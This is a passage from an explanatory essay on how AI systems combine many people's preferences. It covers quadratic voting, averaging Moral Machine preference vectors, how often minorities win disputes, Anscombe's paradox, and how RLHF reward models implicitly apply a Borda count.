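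$$60 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 190, \qquad 40 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 253$$

| Method | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 60 | 40 | passes |
| Quadratic voting | about 190 | about 253 | fails |
| Adding points | 600 | 1,600 | fails |

If the opponents spent only 20 points each, adding points would still defeat the rule, by 800 to 600, but quadratic voting would pass it, by about 190 to 179. All three methods count $x$ points as $x^s$ votes, and the developer decides how much conviction counts by choosing $s$. With $s = 0$, everyone who spends anything has one vote. Quadratic voting uses $s = 1/2$, and adding points uses $s = 1$. The forty opponents defeat the rule if they spend more than 15 points each when the developer adds points, or more than 22.5 each under quadratic voting, but they can never defeat it when $s = 0$.

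The same weights can also be used to average exchange rates. In the next table, the sixty supporters again answer 1,000,000 and the forty opponents answer 1,000. The letters show which of the three bills would be approved at the resulting rate. Bill A delays 50,000 people for each death prevented, bill B delays 200,000, and bill C delays 800,000.

| Weight of each answer | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
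|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000,000 (A, B and C) | 600,400 (A and B) | about 63,100 (A) |
| Quadratic votes | 1,000 (none) | about 429,000 (A and B) | about 19,300 (none) |
| Points | 1,000 (none) | about 273,000 (A and B) | about 6,600 (none) |

The median's result reverses as soon as conviction counts. With the arithmetic mean, the same two bills pass in every row, even when the opponents have almost three times as much total weight, because the opponents' answers are such small numbers.

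Giving everyone the same total also prevents a single person who refuses to trade from settling the result for everyone. Someone who says that no number of prevented deaths could justify a delay can spend at most 100 points on opposing it. He could fairly object that a finite score misrepresents his view.

The equal budget fills in Harsanyi's missing weights by assuming that everyone has the same total capacity to care. Someone who feels strongly about every issue on the list has no more influence than someone who is bored by all of them. The result also depends on which issues are listed. Suppose the developer adds a question about abortion, which the opponents of waiting periods also care deeply about. If the opponents move half their 40 points to it and the supporters' points stay where they were, quadratic voting passes the waiting period instead of rejecting it, though nobody has changed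 their mind about guns. An AI system makes far more kinds of trade-off than any survey can list, so someone always has to choose which issues compete for the points.

### Why the square root

In 2012 the economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting, in which members of a group buy votes on a decision. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) describes a city deciding whether to build bicycle lanes. A resident can buy one vote for or against the lanes for $1, two for $4, three for $9, and so on.

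Suppose the lanes are worth $u$ dollars to a resident, and she thinks each vote she buys raises the chance of getting them by $q$. Buying $v$ votes then gives her an expected benefit, after paying for them, of

$$q u v - v^2$$

which is greatest at $v = qu/2$. If everyone has the same estimate of $q$, a person who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, and the side that values its outcome more in total wins. A flat price doesn't work like this. If each vote cost $1, she would buy none when $qu$ was below 1, and as many as she could afford when it was above.

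If residents bought votes with real money, a rich resident could spend as much on a mild preference as a poor one could on a desperate need. Quarfoot and colleagues instead gave participants equal budgets of artificial credits, partly to avoid such income effects. But the number of votes a person casts on an issue then shows only how much it matters to them compared with the other issues on the list, so any comparison between people comes entirely from giving them the same budget.

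In the worked example, what the numbers mean therefore depends on what people thought they were doing. If they were spending credits under a quadratic price, the opponents' 40 credits against the supporters' 10 suggest that the issue matters twice as much to opponents, and quadratic voting is the right way to add up intensity. If they were rating importance directly, 40 against 10 means the issue matters four times as much to opponents, and adding the points is right. Taking the square root of direct ratings discounts strong feelings, as preference training also tends to do.

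### Surveys on guns and abortion

Quarfoot and colleagues tested the method on registered American voters in February 2016. They asked about ten proposals, including background checks for all gun buyers and a nationwide ban on abortion in nearly all circumstances. Of the participants, 1,095 used a seven-point rating scale (a *Likert scale*) from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", 1,048 each spent 100 credits on quadratic votes, and 1,055 did both.

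On the rating scale, answers about abortion clustered at the two ends and answers about background checks at the "in favor" end. With credits, both sets of answers looked more like a bell curve. Quarfoot and colleagues call this moderation, but part of it results from the limit on credits. Three votes on each of ten proposals use 90 credits and four votes on each use 160, so nobody can take an extreme position on everything. A person who uses fewer credits on abortion than on wages has not necessarily become more moderate about abortion.

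The budget seems to make people think, since they revised about 35% of their answers with credits, compared with about 8% on the rating scale. Of the strongest ratings in favour of a proposal, 42% came from people who asked for information about how to influence policy on it. Quadratic voting separated these strong supporters by how many votes they bought, and those who bought more were more likely to ask. But asking only took ticking a box, which is a weak test of commitment, and some people apparently bought votes on issues they had no view about to use up their credits.

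Cavaillé and colleagues ran a better test in October 2018, with 3,551 American adults from a panel meant to represent the country. They randomly assigned each person to a rating scale, a rating scale followed by a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. The ten issues included stricter laws on buying guns and a nationwide abortion ban. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize they would give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration.

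Most people who used the plain rating scale strongly supported stricter gun laws, but in the group that also answered the importance question, not every supporter found the issue personally important. Votes in the quadratic group predicted donations significantly better than ratings in the plain-scale group. Adding the importance question produced no statistically detectable improvement. Quadratic votes on gun control also distinguished gun owners from other people better than ratings did.

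Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. Quadratic votes were again more closely related to how much people wrote, by a factor of at least two. But the smaller sample made the estimates less precise and left it unclear whether quadratic voting did better than the importance question. The study compares ways of measuring intensity, so it doesn't show whether the opponents of gun control care enough to outweigh the larger number of supporters.

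The test also relies on behaviour, because Cavaillé and colleagues define intensity by how likely someone is to take action that requires money, time or effort. That is sensible for predicting politics, but a donation depends on a person's income as well as how much is at stake for them, and writing to a senator takes time and confidence. They ask whether we can assume that two people who both spend nine credits on a proposal care about it equally. Their experiment cannot answer that question, yet an aggregation rule that adds the votes has to assume the two people care equally.

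Other evidence suggests that the details of quadratic voting matter. *I can show what I really like* reports two randomised experiments in which quadratic voting, with enough credits, matched people's behaviour better than rating scales did. In a preliminary follow-up, Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found no clear improvement over rating scales when it used a budget with a flat price, or a quadratic price without a budget. Better measurement may not change decisions, though. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave councillors in Brisbane summaries of residents' opinions in either quadratic voting or rating-scale format. The councillors' votes followed residents' opinions about equally closely with either format, but the study included only about 25 councillors.

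### How often an intense minority would win

Casella and Sanchez studied voting outcomes rather than answers. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians and asked them about four proposals then being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual teaching, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants first gave their position on each proposal and divided 100 points among the four by importance. Half then used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. The other half had one ordinary vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to use on any of them.

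Both methods gave the same four results as majority voting. On immigration, 136 people in the quadratic group opposed the proposal and 130 supported it, and the quadratic totals were 124.6 against and 124.4 for. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 random electorates from each group's answers. On average across several assumptions about how people vote, a minority won at least one of the four decisions in 30% of elections with quadratic voting and 35% with bonus votes.

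To judge whether those victories were worth having, they added up the points of everyone on the winning side of each proposal. On their scale, a coin toss scores zero and always choosing the side with more points scores 100%. Quadratic voting scored 98%, compared with 94% for majority voting in the same electorates, and bonus votes scored 85%, compared with 71% for majority voting. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 31% of the cases where quadratic voting let a minority win, the total was lower than under majority voting. One reason is that 40% of people chose the single heavy vote, whereas the points they had given implied that only 24% should.

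Even the favourable scores depend on the assumption that is hardest to justify, that a point means the same to everyone, because they measure success by adding points across people. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the scores as evidence that counting intensity makes people better off.

### Whether counting intensity is more neutral

RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting, and its *Quadratic Voting* presents the method as a kind of equality. Everyone has the same amount of "voice", and people who use a lot of it on one issue have less for the rest. Giving everyone one vote on every issue is also a kind of equality. The disagreement is about whether people should have equal power over each decision or over the whole list. Both methods satisfy anonymity and treat the two sides of an issue alike, so procedural neutrality doesn't favour either method.

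Counting intensity predictably helps whichever side cares more. A developer who already knows which side cares more about guns can choose the result by deciding whether to count intensity. Committing to a method before seeing any answers would help, but on famous issues most developers will have a fair idea of what the answers will be.

A fixed budget discourages exaggeration but does not remove the incentive for it. In the bicycle-lane formula, the number of votes a person buys depends on how much she cares and on $q$, the chance that a vote will matter. When several issues share a budget, she does best to spend less where the result looks certain and more where it looks close, even if the certain issue matters more to her. Averaging whole preference vectors also gives people reasons to misreport.

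Organised groups have a further advantage. An activist who spends all 100 credits on gun control gets ten votes. If she persuades four friends who don't care about the issue to spend 25 credits each on it, they add twenty. The square root rule limits her own influence but rewards her for recruiting people who don't care. In the totals, this looks the same as widespread concern. Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) studied a different model, in which members of a group can declare themselves neutral to avoid a disagreement. In large enough groups, one stable pattern is for the minority to push so much harder that it outweighs its smaller numbers, and another is for the majority to push harder, so the model doesn't predict which side will dominate.

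Intensity can also come from fanaticism. A single-issue voter who spends all 100 of his credits on guns gets about as many quadratic votes on that issue as three people who spend ten credits each. Under a linear point system, he gets as many points as ten of them. His preference counts the same whether he is a shopkeeper who has survived two robberies or someone who has spent years listening to people who told him to be angry. Slaveholders in the American South were also an intense minority, and the enslaved people, who had far more at stake, could not vote.

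Abortion raises a more basic objection to counting intensity. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child would think it equally wrong if it didn't upset him. Someone who believes that women have a right to end a pregnancy doesn't think the right grows stronger when more people feel strongly about it. Counting intensity treats both claims as facts about how strongly people feel, and neither side would accept that description of the dispute. Counting each person equally has a similar fault, but at least it doesn't give people more say for being more upset.

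Counting intensity gives minorities only limited protection. Suppose everyone in the majority spends 10 points supporting a rule, and everyone in the minority spends all 100 of their points opposing it. If the developer adds up the points, the minority needs 10 people out of 100 to win. Under quadratic voting, it needs 25. A minority of 24 narrowly loses, and its members have no points left for any other issue. If the majority feels as strongly as the minority, counting intensity doesn't help the minority at all.

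## Checking how often the minority gets its way

A group that makes up 30% of the population should have about 30% of the influence on an average of everyone's preference vectors, but it won't necessarily win 30% of the disputes. Averaging looks like better protection for minorities than counting intensity because each person's vector moves the result slightly towards that person's view.

### One vector for 1.3 million people

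*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* carried out this averaging with Moral Machine data. Its system describes each possible outcome of a crash by 23 numbers, including how many girls, elderly men or dogs would die and whether they were crossing legally. A person's preference vector $\beta$ has one weight for each number, and the outcome $x$ gets the score

$$\beta \cdot x = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_{23} x_{23}$$

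For each visitor, the researchers found the vector that made that visitor's choices between pairs of outcomes most likely. They then averaged the vectors. In an emergency, the car would score the available outcomes with the average vector and choose the one with the highest score. It would have only a split second, too little time to consult 1.3 million separate models.

The 18.3 million choices come to about 14 per person, which is few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, vectors that were each fitted to 30 choices identified the correct winner 84.3% of the time. The researchers expected much of the error to cancel out in the average. The method also assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so a person who chooses very consistently gets a longer vector and therefore more influence.

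To test the average, the researchers compared its results with those of a vote among the individual models. When there were two options, the average matched the winner of the vote in 98.2% of cases. Since a vote between two options is majority rule, this score measures how often the average agreed with the majority, not how the people in the minority fared.

### The minority's share of disputes

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority prevails under this kind of average. Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same vector. The minority is a share $a$ of the population. Both vectors have length one, and the angle $p$ between them ranges from 0°, where the groups agree on everything, to 180°, where they are exact opposites.

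A person prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ if her vector gives the difference $x - y$ a positive score. A line through the origin, at right angles to her vector, separates the differences she likes from those she dislikes. The two groups' lines cross at the angle $p$, so the groups disagree only about differences that fall in the two wedges between the lines. If differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance of a dispute is

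$$\frac{2p}{360^\circ} = \frac{p}{180^\circ}$$

Let the majority's vector be $(1, 0)$ and the minority's $(\cos p, \sin p)$. Weighting each by its group's size gives the average

$$(1 - a + a\cos p,\; a \sin p)$$

The angle $q$ between this average and the majority's vector therefore satisfies

$$\tan q = \frac{a \sin p}{1 - a + a \cos p}$$

By the same reasoning as before, the average differs from the majority's choice in $q/180^\circ$ of all decisions. The minority gets its way in all of these, because the average matches both groups' choice whenever they agree. Dividing by the chance of a dispute gives the share of disputes that the minority wins, $q/p$.

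If a minority of 30% is at 90° to the majority, $\tan q = 0.3/0.7$, so $q$ is about 23.2° and the minority wins about 26% of the disputes. At 150°, $q$ is about 18.8° and the minority wins about 12.5% of them.

| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
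| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average adds the two groups' scores, weighted by size, so the 30% win a dispute only if the difference matters to them more than 7/3 times as much as it does to the 70%. Many disputes meet this condition at 90°, because something that matters greatly to one group may hardly matter to the other. The share falls near 180° because whatever one group strongly wants, the other opposes about as strongly, so the larger group almost always wins.

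Minorities therefore do best under averaging when people agree on what is good and differ only in their exchange rates, as with landfill and gasoline. If nobody gives a negative weight to something that others count as good, no two vectors can be more than 90° apart, and a 30% minority wins at least 26% of disputes. The angle can be larger only if people disagree about whether something is good at all, as many do about access to abortion, so minorities tend to get the least from averaging on contested issues.

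### When groups misreport their views

These shares assume honest answers. Feffer and colleagues also treated the choice of vectors as a game in which each group reports whatever serves it best. They proved that the majority can always cancel out the minority's report. With a 30% minority at 90°, if both groups answer honestly, the average is 23.2° away from the majority's true vector. If the majority instead reports a vector 25.4° from its true one, on the side away from the minority, the average points exactly along the majority's true vector, because $0.7 \sin 25.4^\circ \approx 0.3$.

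The minority has no answer to this. The furthest it can ever turn the average away from the majority's reported vector is

$$\arcsin\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a 30% minority, that is 25.4°, which the minority's honest report already achieves in this example. Neither group can now do better by changing its report, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. It is a "pure" one because neither group chooses its report at random. The share of disputes the minority wins has fallen from 26% to zero.

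The majority wins every dispute in every pure equilibrium of the model. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the angle $p$ is less than $180^\circ - \arcsin(a/(1-a))$, which is about 154.6° for a 30% minority and 138.2° for a 40% one. Beyond that angle, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the model predicts no stable outcome.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. This seems to overestimate how much effort people will make, since one report in a million barely changes the average. Moral Machine visitors also answered questions about crashes rather than entering vectors directly. This kind of manipulation would be more plausible if a campaign told its supporters how to answer.

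A developer could remove the incentive to misreport by using the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of each weight separately. But in the two-group model, more than half the people have the majority's vector, so every median is the majority's weight. The minority then loses every dispute even when everyone reports honestly, just as the smaller camp does when the median sets a single exchange rate.

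### How far the model applies

Feffer and colleagues assume that everyone in a group has the same views, which real groups don't, to isolate the effect of averaging. They argue that the problem remains when views vary within a group. How serious it is depends on how far apart people's vectors are.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, measured the angles between vectors in three datasets. The 137 vectors fitted to Moral Machine data were only 21° apart on average, and no two were more than 54° apart. Among 404 people who had compared kidney patients, the average angle was 57° and the maximum was 147°. Among 19 people connected with a food charity in Pittsburgh, the average was 62° and the maximum was about 110°.

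Because the voters' vectors were this close, averaging did little harm. The results imply that even the worst-served voter agreed with the average on about 81% of comparisons in the Moral Machine data, 58% in the food data and 33% in the kidney data. Baharav and colleagues then kept only the two features in each dataset that spread the voters' vectors furthest apart. This reduced the worst-served voter's agreement with the average in the kidney data to less than 0.1% of comparisons. An average that looks acceptable across many features can therefore be extremely one-sided on the few that divide people.

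The assumption that differences point in every direction equally often is also strong. It makes the angle depend on the units. In the gun-permit example, if one feature is a death and the other is a delay to one person, the two camps' vectors are less than a tenth of a degree apart, because both camps care far more about one death than about one delay. If the second feature is a delay to 31,600 people, the vectors are about 86° apart. Neither camp has changed its mind, but the assumption now implies that choices between deaths and very large numbers of delays are common. The share $q/p$ also counts all disputes equally, whether they concern a life or a few minutes.

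### Drawing one person at random

*Random dictatorship* draws one person from the population at random and lets that person's view decide, so a 30% minority has exactly a 30% chance of getting its way, whatever the angle. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn, and in that case a truthful report gives them the best result.

If a developer draws one person at random and builds that person's vector into the system, the minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none. If the developer draws again for each decision, the minority wins about 30% of disputes in the long run, but two identical cases can get opposite treatment. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model can have the same expected effect on everyone's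 welfare as a random draw, if people's preferences fit linear vectors like these. That model chooses between options at random, with set probabilities, so identical cases can still be treated differently.

Feffer and colleagues collect several older objections. The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought that such methods leave too much to chance, and they ignore everyone except the person drawn. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle major social decisions. Extremists also get their proportional share of decisions. If one person in a thousand wants something monstrous, a system that draws a new person for each of a million decisions will follow such people about a thousand times.

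Random dictatorship also does badly when there is an obvious compromise, as *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) points out. Suppose 70 people want a 30-day wait for gun permits, 30 want no wait, and all of them would be nearly as happy with three days. Random dictatorship never selects three days, because it is nobody's first choice. It also doesn't account for how much is at stake. It enacts a mild preference of the majority 70% of the time, even if the result ruins the minority.

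*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no method can reproduce random dictatorship from pooled pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the people rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and random dictatorship would never choose B. If instead all six rankings are equally common, every pair still splits 50–50, but random dictatorship would choose B a third of the time. In practice, a developer who keeps only the totals for each pair cannot tell these populations apart.

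### A proportional rule without chance

Baharav and colleagues propose replacing the arithmetic mean of the vectors with their *angular mean*, the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's vector. With two groups, it minimises

$$(1-a)\,q^2 + a\,(p-q)^2$$

which gives $q = ap$. The minority's share of disputes, $q/p$, is then exactly $a$. At 150°, a 30% minority wins 30% of the disputes instead of 12.5%. (If the groups are exact opposites, two directions tie, and the developer has to pick one.)

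Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean agrees with each group on a share of comparisons at least as large as the group's share of the population, for any number of groups, if the differences between the compared options point in every direction equally often. This standard is easier to meet than winning a proportional share of disputes, because it also counts comparisons on which everyone agrees. Under the ordinary average, a 30% minority at 90° to the majority wins only 26% of disputes but agrees with the result on 63% of all comparisons, which meets the easier standard. At 150°, the minority agrees with the result on only 27% of comparisons, which does not.

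The guarantee is also weak for people whose views are unique. For one person among 404, it requires agreement on only 0.25% of comparisons. In the kidney data with two features, the angular mean raised the worst-served voter's agreement from under 0.1% to about 0.8%, which meets the standard but is still very low.

No fixed vector can be proportional within every set of options. Suppose the options differ only in how far they restrict abortion, and one group wants more restriction while the other wants less. The vector must rank them in the order one group prefers, so the other group can get its share only on other questions.

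Rules that adjust as they go can do better. *Proportional Sequential Borda* builds a ranking one item at a time and, after placing an item, reduces the weight of the voters who helped put it there. In the same kidney data, it gave the worst-served voter about 19% agreement. But the rule has no fixed rate for trading one value against another, so it may rank the same two items differently depending on which other items are being ranked. That makes it harder to say in advance what the system will do.

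### Losing one issue or all of them

Suppose a population decides ten issues by majority vote, and each vote splits 60–40. If people's positions on the issues are independent, the average person wins six times, and only about one in 10,000 loses all ten. If the same 40% are in the minority every time, they lose all ten. The vote totals are the same in both cases, so a developer who looks at one issue at a time will miss the difference.

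A group that loses in this way on one issue after another is a *persistent minority*. For example, unionists held a majority in Northern Ireland's parliament from its creation in 1921 until its suspension in 1972. Nationalists, roughly a third of the population, could vote in every election but had no realistic chance of governing.

An AI system that uses one vector for every decision could put people in a similar position. Baharav and colleagues worry that a fixed rule will keep favoring some viewpoints and overriding others. Under ordinary averaging, a 30% minority whose vector is at 90° to the majority's loses 37% of all decisions, while the majority loses 13%. At 150°, the figures are 73% and 10%. A minority in a legislature can sometimes trade votes, join a coalition or split the majority, but people cannot bargain with an average vector, which stays the same until the developer changes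 it.

One response is to judge a rule by how people do over a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested voting rules over 100 rounds of simulated Moral Machine decisions, using a model of each country as a voter. Rules of this kind often use the results of earlier rounds to give more influence to people who have lost repeatedly. This works well if the issues are similar in importance, but poorly for somebody who believes that abortion is killing, loses on that issue, and wins a series of decisions about landfill in return.

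### Anscombe's paradox

Even when the majority decides every issue, most people can lose on most issues. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this possibility, and an example with five voters and three issues is enough to show it.

| | Waiting periods | Carbon tax | Rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | for | against | against |
| Voter 2 | against | for | against |
| Voter 3 | against | against | for |
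| Voter 4 | for | for | for |
| Voter 5 | for | for | for |
| Majority | for (3–2) | for (3–2) | for (3–2) |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues, while voters 4 and 5 win on all three. If the five instead choose between adopting all three measures and rejecting all three, and each picks the option that matches more of their positions, rejection wins by three votes to two. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that such reversals can occur even when voters consider the issues equally important.

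Averaging vectors doesn't avoid the paradox here. If "for" is +1 and "against" is −1, the average points the same way as the vectors of voters 4 and 5. The other three voters' vectors are each about 109° away from it. If the differences between the options point in every direction equally often, each of these three voters, who are a majority of the population, disagrees with the average on about 61% of comparisons.

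According to *The Price of Majority Support* (2022), the paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the votes across the issues. If more than half the people lost on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of all votes would be on the losing side. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also cannot occur if every two voters differ on fewer than about 41% of the issues. Contested issues are the least likely to meet either condition. To find out whether most people lose on most issues, a developer has to keep each person's answers together and count how often the system's choices match that person's answers.

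## Training a language model on pooled judgements

Most developers of language models show raters pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train the model to write the kind of reply that raters choose. The best-known form of this *preference training* is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These developers never compute an average of people's values, but preference training still combines many people's judgements into one standard, by a rule that few developers have consciously chosen.

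### One score from many raters

RLHF begins with a *reward model*, a network that gives every reply a score. The usual version assumes that a rater picks reply $a$ over reply $b$ with probability

$$\sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are the same. The developer adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible, then trains the language model to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

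The reward model's input includes the reply but no information about the rater. If 60 people prefer one reply and 40 prefer another, the formula can only treat the 40 as people who share the majority's values but chose differently by chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

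The *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces, let that company's richer customers outvote poorer ones, though nobody there had decided that they should. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules and point out that developers end up with a particular voting rule even when they mean to stay agnostic.

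### Ranking by average win rate

That voting rule is the *Borda count*. In an election it awards points according to each candidate's position on every ballot, but in preference training it amounts to an average win rate:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of replies, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference training scores one reply above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, raters who see every pair equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

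The reason is fairly simple. Leaving aside a small technical correction, the best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each reply as it actually received:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

If the two sides differed, raising or lowering $r(a)$ a little would improve the fit. A reply with a higher score has a larger left-hand side, so it must have won more comparisons.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

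| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five put blue first. Solving the equations above gives red a score about 0.31 higher than blue's, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Green is nobody's favourite, yet including it changes the winner, which violates a condition that voting theorists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

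The same thing can happen with gun permits. Suppose sixty people's first choice is a permit with a waiting period, their second is a permit without one, and their last is to abolish permits. The other forty most want permits without a wait, then abolition, then a waiting period. If raters compare only replies for and against the wait, the waiting period wins 60 to 40. If they also compare each of these with a reply that recommends abolition, "no wait" wins 140 comparisons and the waiting period only 120. If the supporters of a wait had been the forty, adding a reply that called for a ban on gun sales could have made the waiting period win in the same way. Developers often have the model write the replies that raters compare, so which side wins may depend on what the model writes.

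Raters can exploit the rule too. If the three who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 4 wins, green rises to 5 and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

The Borda count isn't the mean of people's utilities either. Suppose each of the five gives their favourite colour a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0. If the three who like blue give red 0.9, red's total is 4.7 and blue's is 3. If they give red only 0.1, red's total falls to 2.3, below blue's. The rankings are the same in both cases, so preference training picks red both times.

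Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study a related problem in which the "voters" are different queries and the "candidates" are the ways a model can answer them. In their example, a compromise that isn't the best answer to any query has the highest total utility, but the Borda count rejects it. They prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can't guarantee a good result, and that the worst case gets worse as the number of ways of answering grows. Oko and colleagues are less pessimistic, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the title of a paper cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026).

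A developer could instead ask raters for numerical utilities and fit a model to them by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this would give the average utility, but it would bring back the problem of comparing one person's numbers with another's.

To make training follow majorities more closely, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a *maximal lottery*. This is a set of probabilities for the possible replies that no other set beats on average when raters compare replies drawn from each. A reply that beats every other head to head gets a probability of one, so blue always wins in the colour example. If red instead beat blue, blue beat green and green beat red by equal margins, each colour would get a probability of one third. They prove that a family of existing methods, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates these lotteries, and they report that it followed majorities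 more closely than standard RLHF in controlled experiments.

When a contested issue has two opposed replies, a maximal lottery always gives the larger camp's reply, whether that camp has 51% of the raters or 99%. It removes an accidental departure from majority rule, which is an improvement only if the developer wanted majority rule.

### Strong preferences count for less

A rater who slightly prefers one reply and a rater who finds the other appalling both click the same button. The reward model can tell them apart only by how consistently they choose. If the strength of a preference is the difference in utility between two replies, the logistic curve gives these figures:

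| Strength | Chance of picking the preferred reply | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

Raising the strength of a rater's preference from 1 to 4 makes the preferred reply win only about a third more often, because nobody can pick the same reply more than 100% of the time. A slight increase in strength changes the rater's choices about an eleventh as much at strength 4 as at strength 1.

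Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out what this does to a pooled reward model. Suppose each rater has a preference vector $\beta$, and $X$ is the difference between the features of two replies. If these differences follow a bell curve, standard training finds a vector that points in the same direction as a weighted average of the raters' vectors, with weights

$$w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\sigma'(\beta \cdot X)\right]$$

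Here $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$ and $\mathbb{E}_X$ is the average over all comparisons. People who choose confidently get less weight than people who waver.

But the slopes at single points exaggerate the effect, because even a rater with strong views finds some pairs nearly equal. If one rater's preferences have a typical strength of 1 and another's a typical strength of 4, their average slopes are about 0.207 and 0.091. Multiplying each slope by the rater's strength gives the second rater about 1.8 times the influence of the first, though he cares four times as much. Taking the square root of direct ratings, as quadratic voting would, gives him twice the influence.

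Aouad and colleagues go further and claim that raters with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit. That seems too strong, because under their own bell-curve assumption a rater's weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their influence levels off rather than vanishing.

Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 10 units. On average, B is better by 2.3 units. But the 70% choose A 73% of the time, so A is chosen in about 51% of all comparisons, and standard training gives it the higher score. A would still get the higher score if the minority preferred B by 10,000 units.

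Aouad and colleagues' correction changes the loss function. Their *sign estimator* chooses the scores that put as many pairs as possible in the order the rater chose. It ranks replies correctly by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for everyone who values a reply more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount.

The sign estimator tries to follow the majority on each pair, and symmetric disagreement guarantees that the majority and the average agree. In the example with replies A and B, disagreement is not symmetric, and the sign estimator also picks A because A won 51% of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover average utility from comparisons in general.

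Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was GPT-4o-mini, a language model, given a summary of one real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model estimated how likely that person was to prefer each reply in 43,834 pairs drawn from a dataset on helpfulness. The researchers derived a preference vector for each simulated person, averaged the 200 vectors, and checked how closely each method recovered the average from a sample of choices.

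With standard training, the estimated vector was about 63° from the true average, and the two disagreed on 12–13% of pairs. The sign estimator reduced the angle to about 41° and the disagreement to just under 8%. It also did better than a more complicated method that sorted raters into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each.

The result is more impressive because these simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. But they disagreed only mildly, with their chances of preferring a given reply differing by about 10 percentage points on average, and the questions came from ordinary requests for help. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated everyone's distance from the average, the sign estimator's advantage grew, but exaggerating disagreement in this way does not change how symmetric it is. The correction is least reliable when a small, intense camp faces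 a large, mild one, as may often happen on contested issues.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

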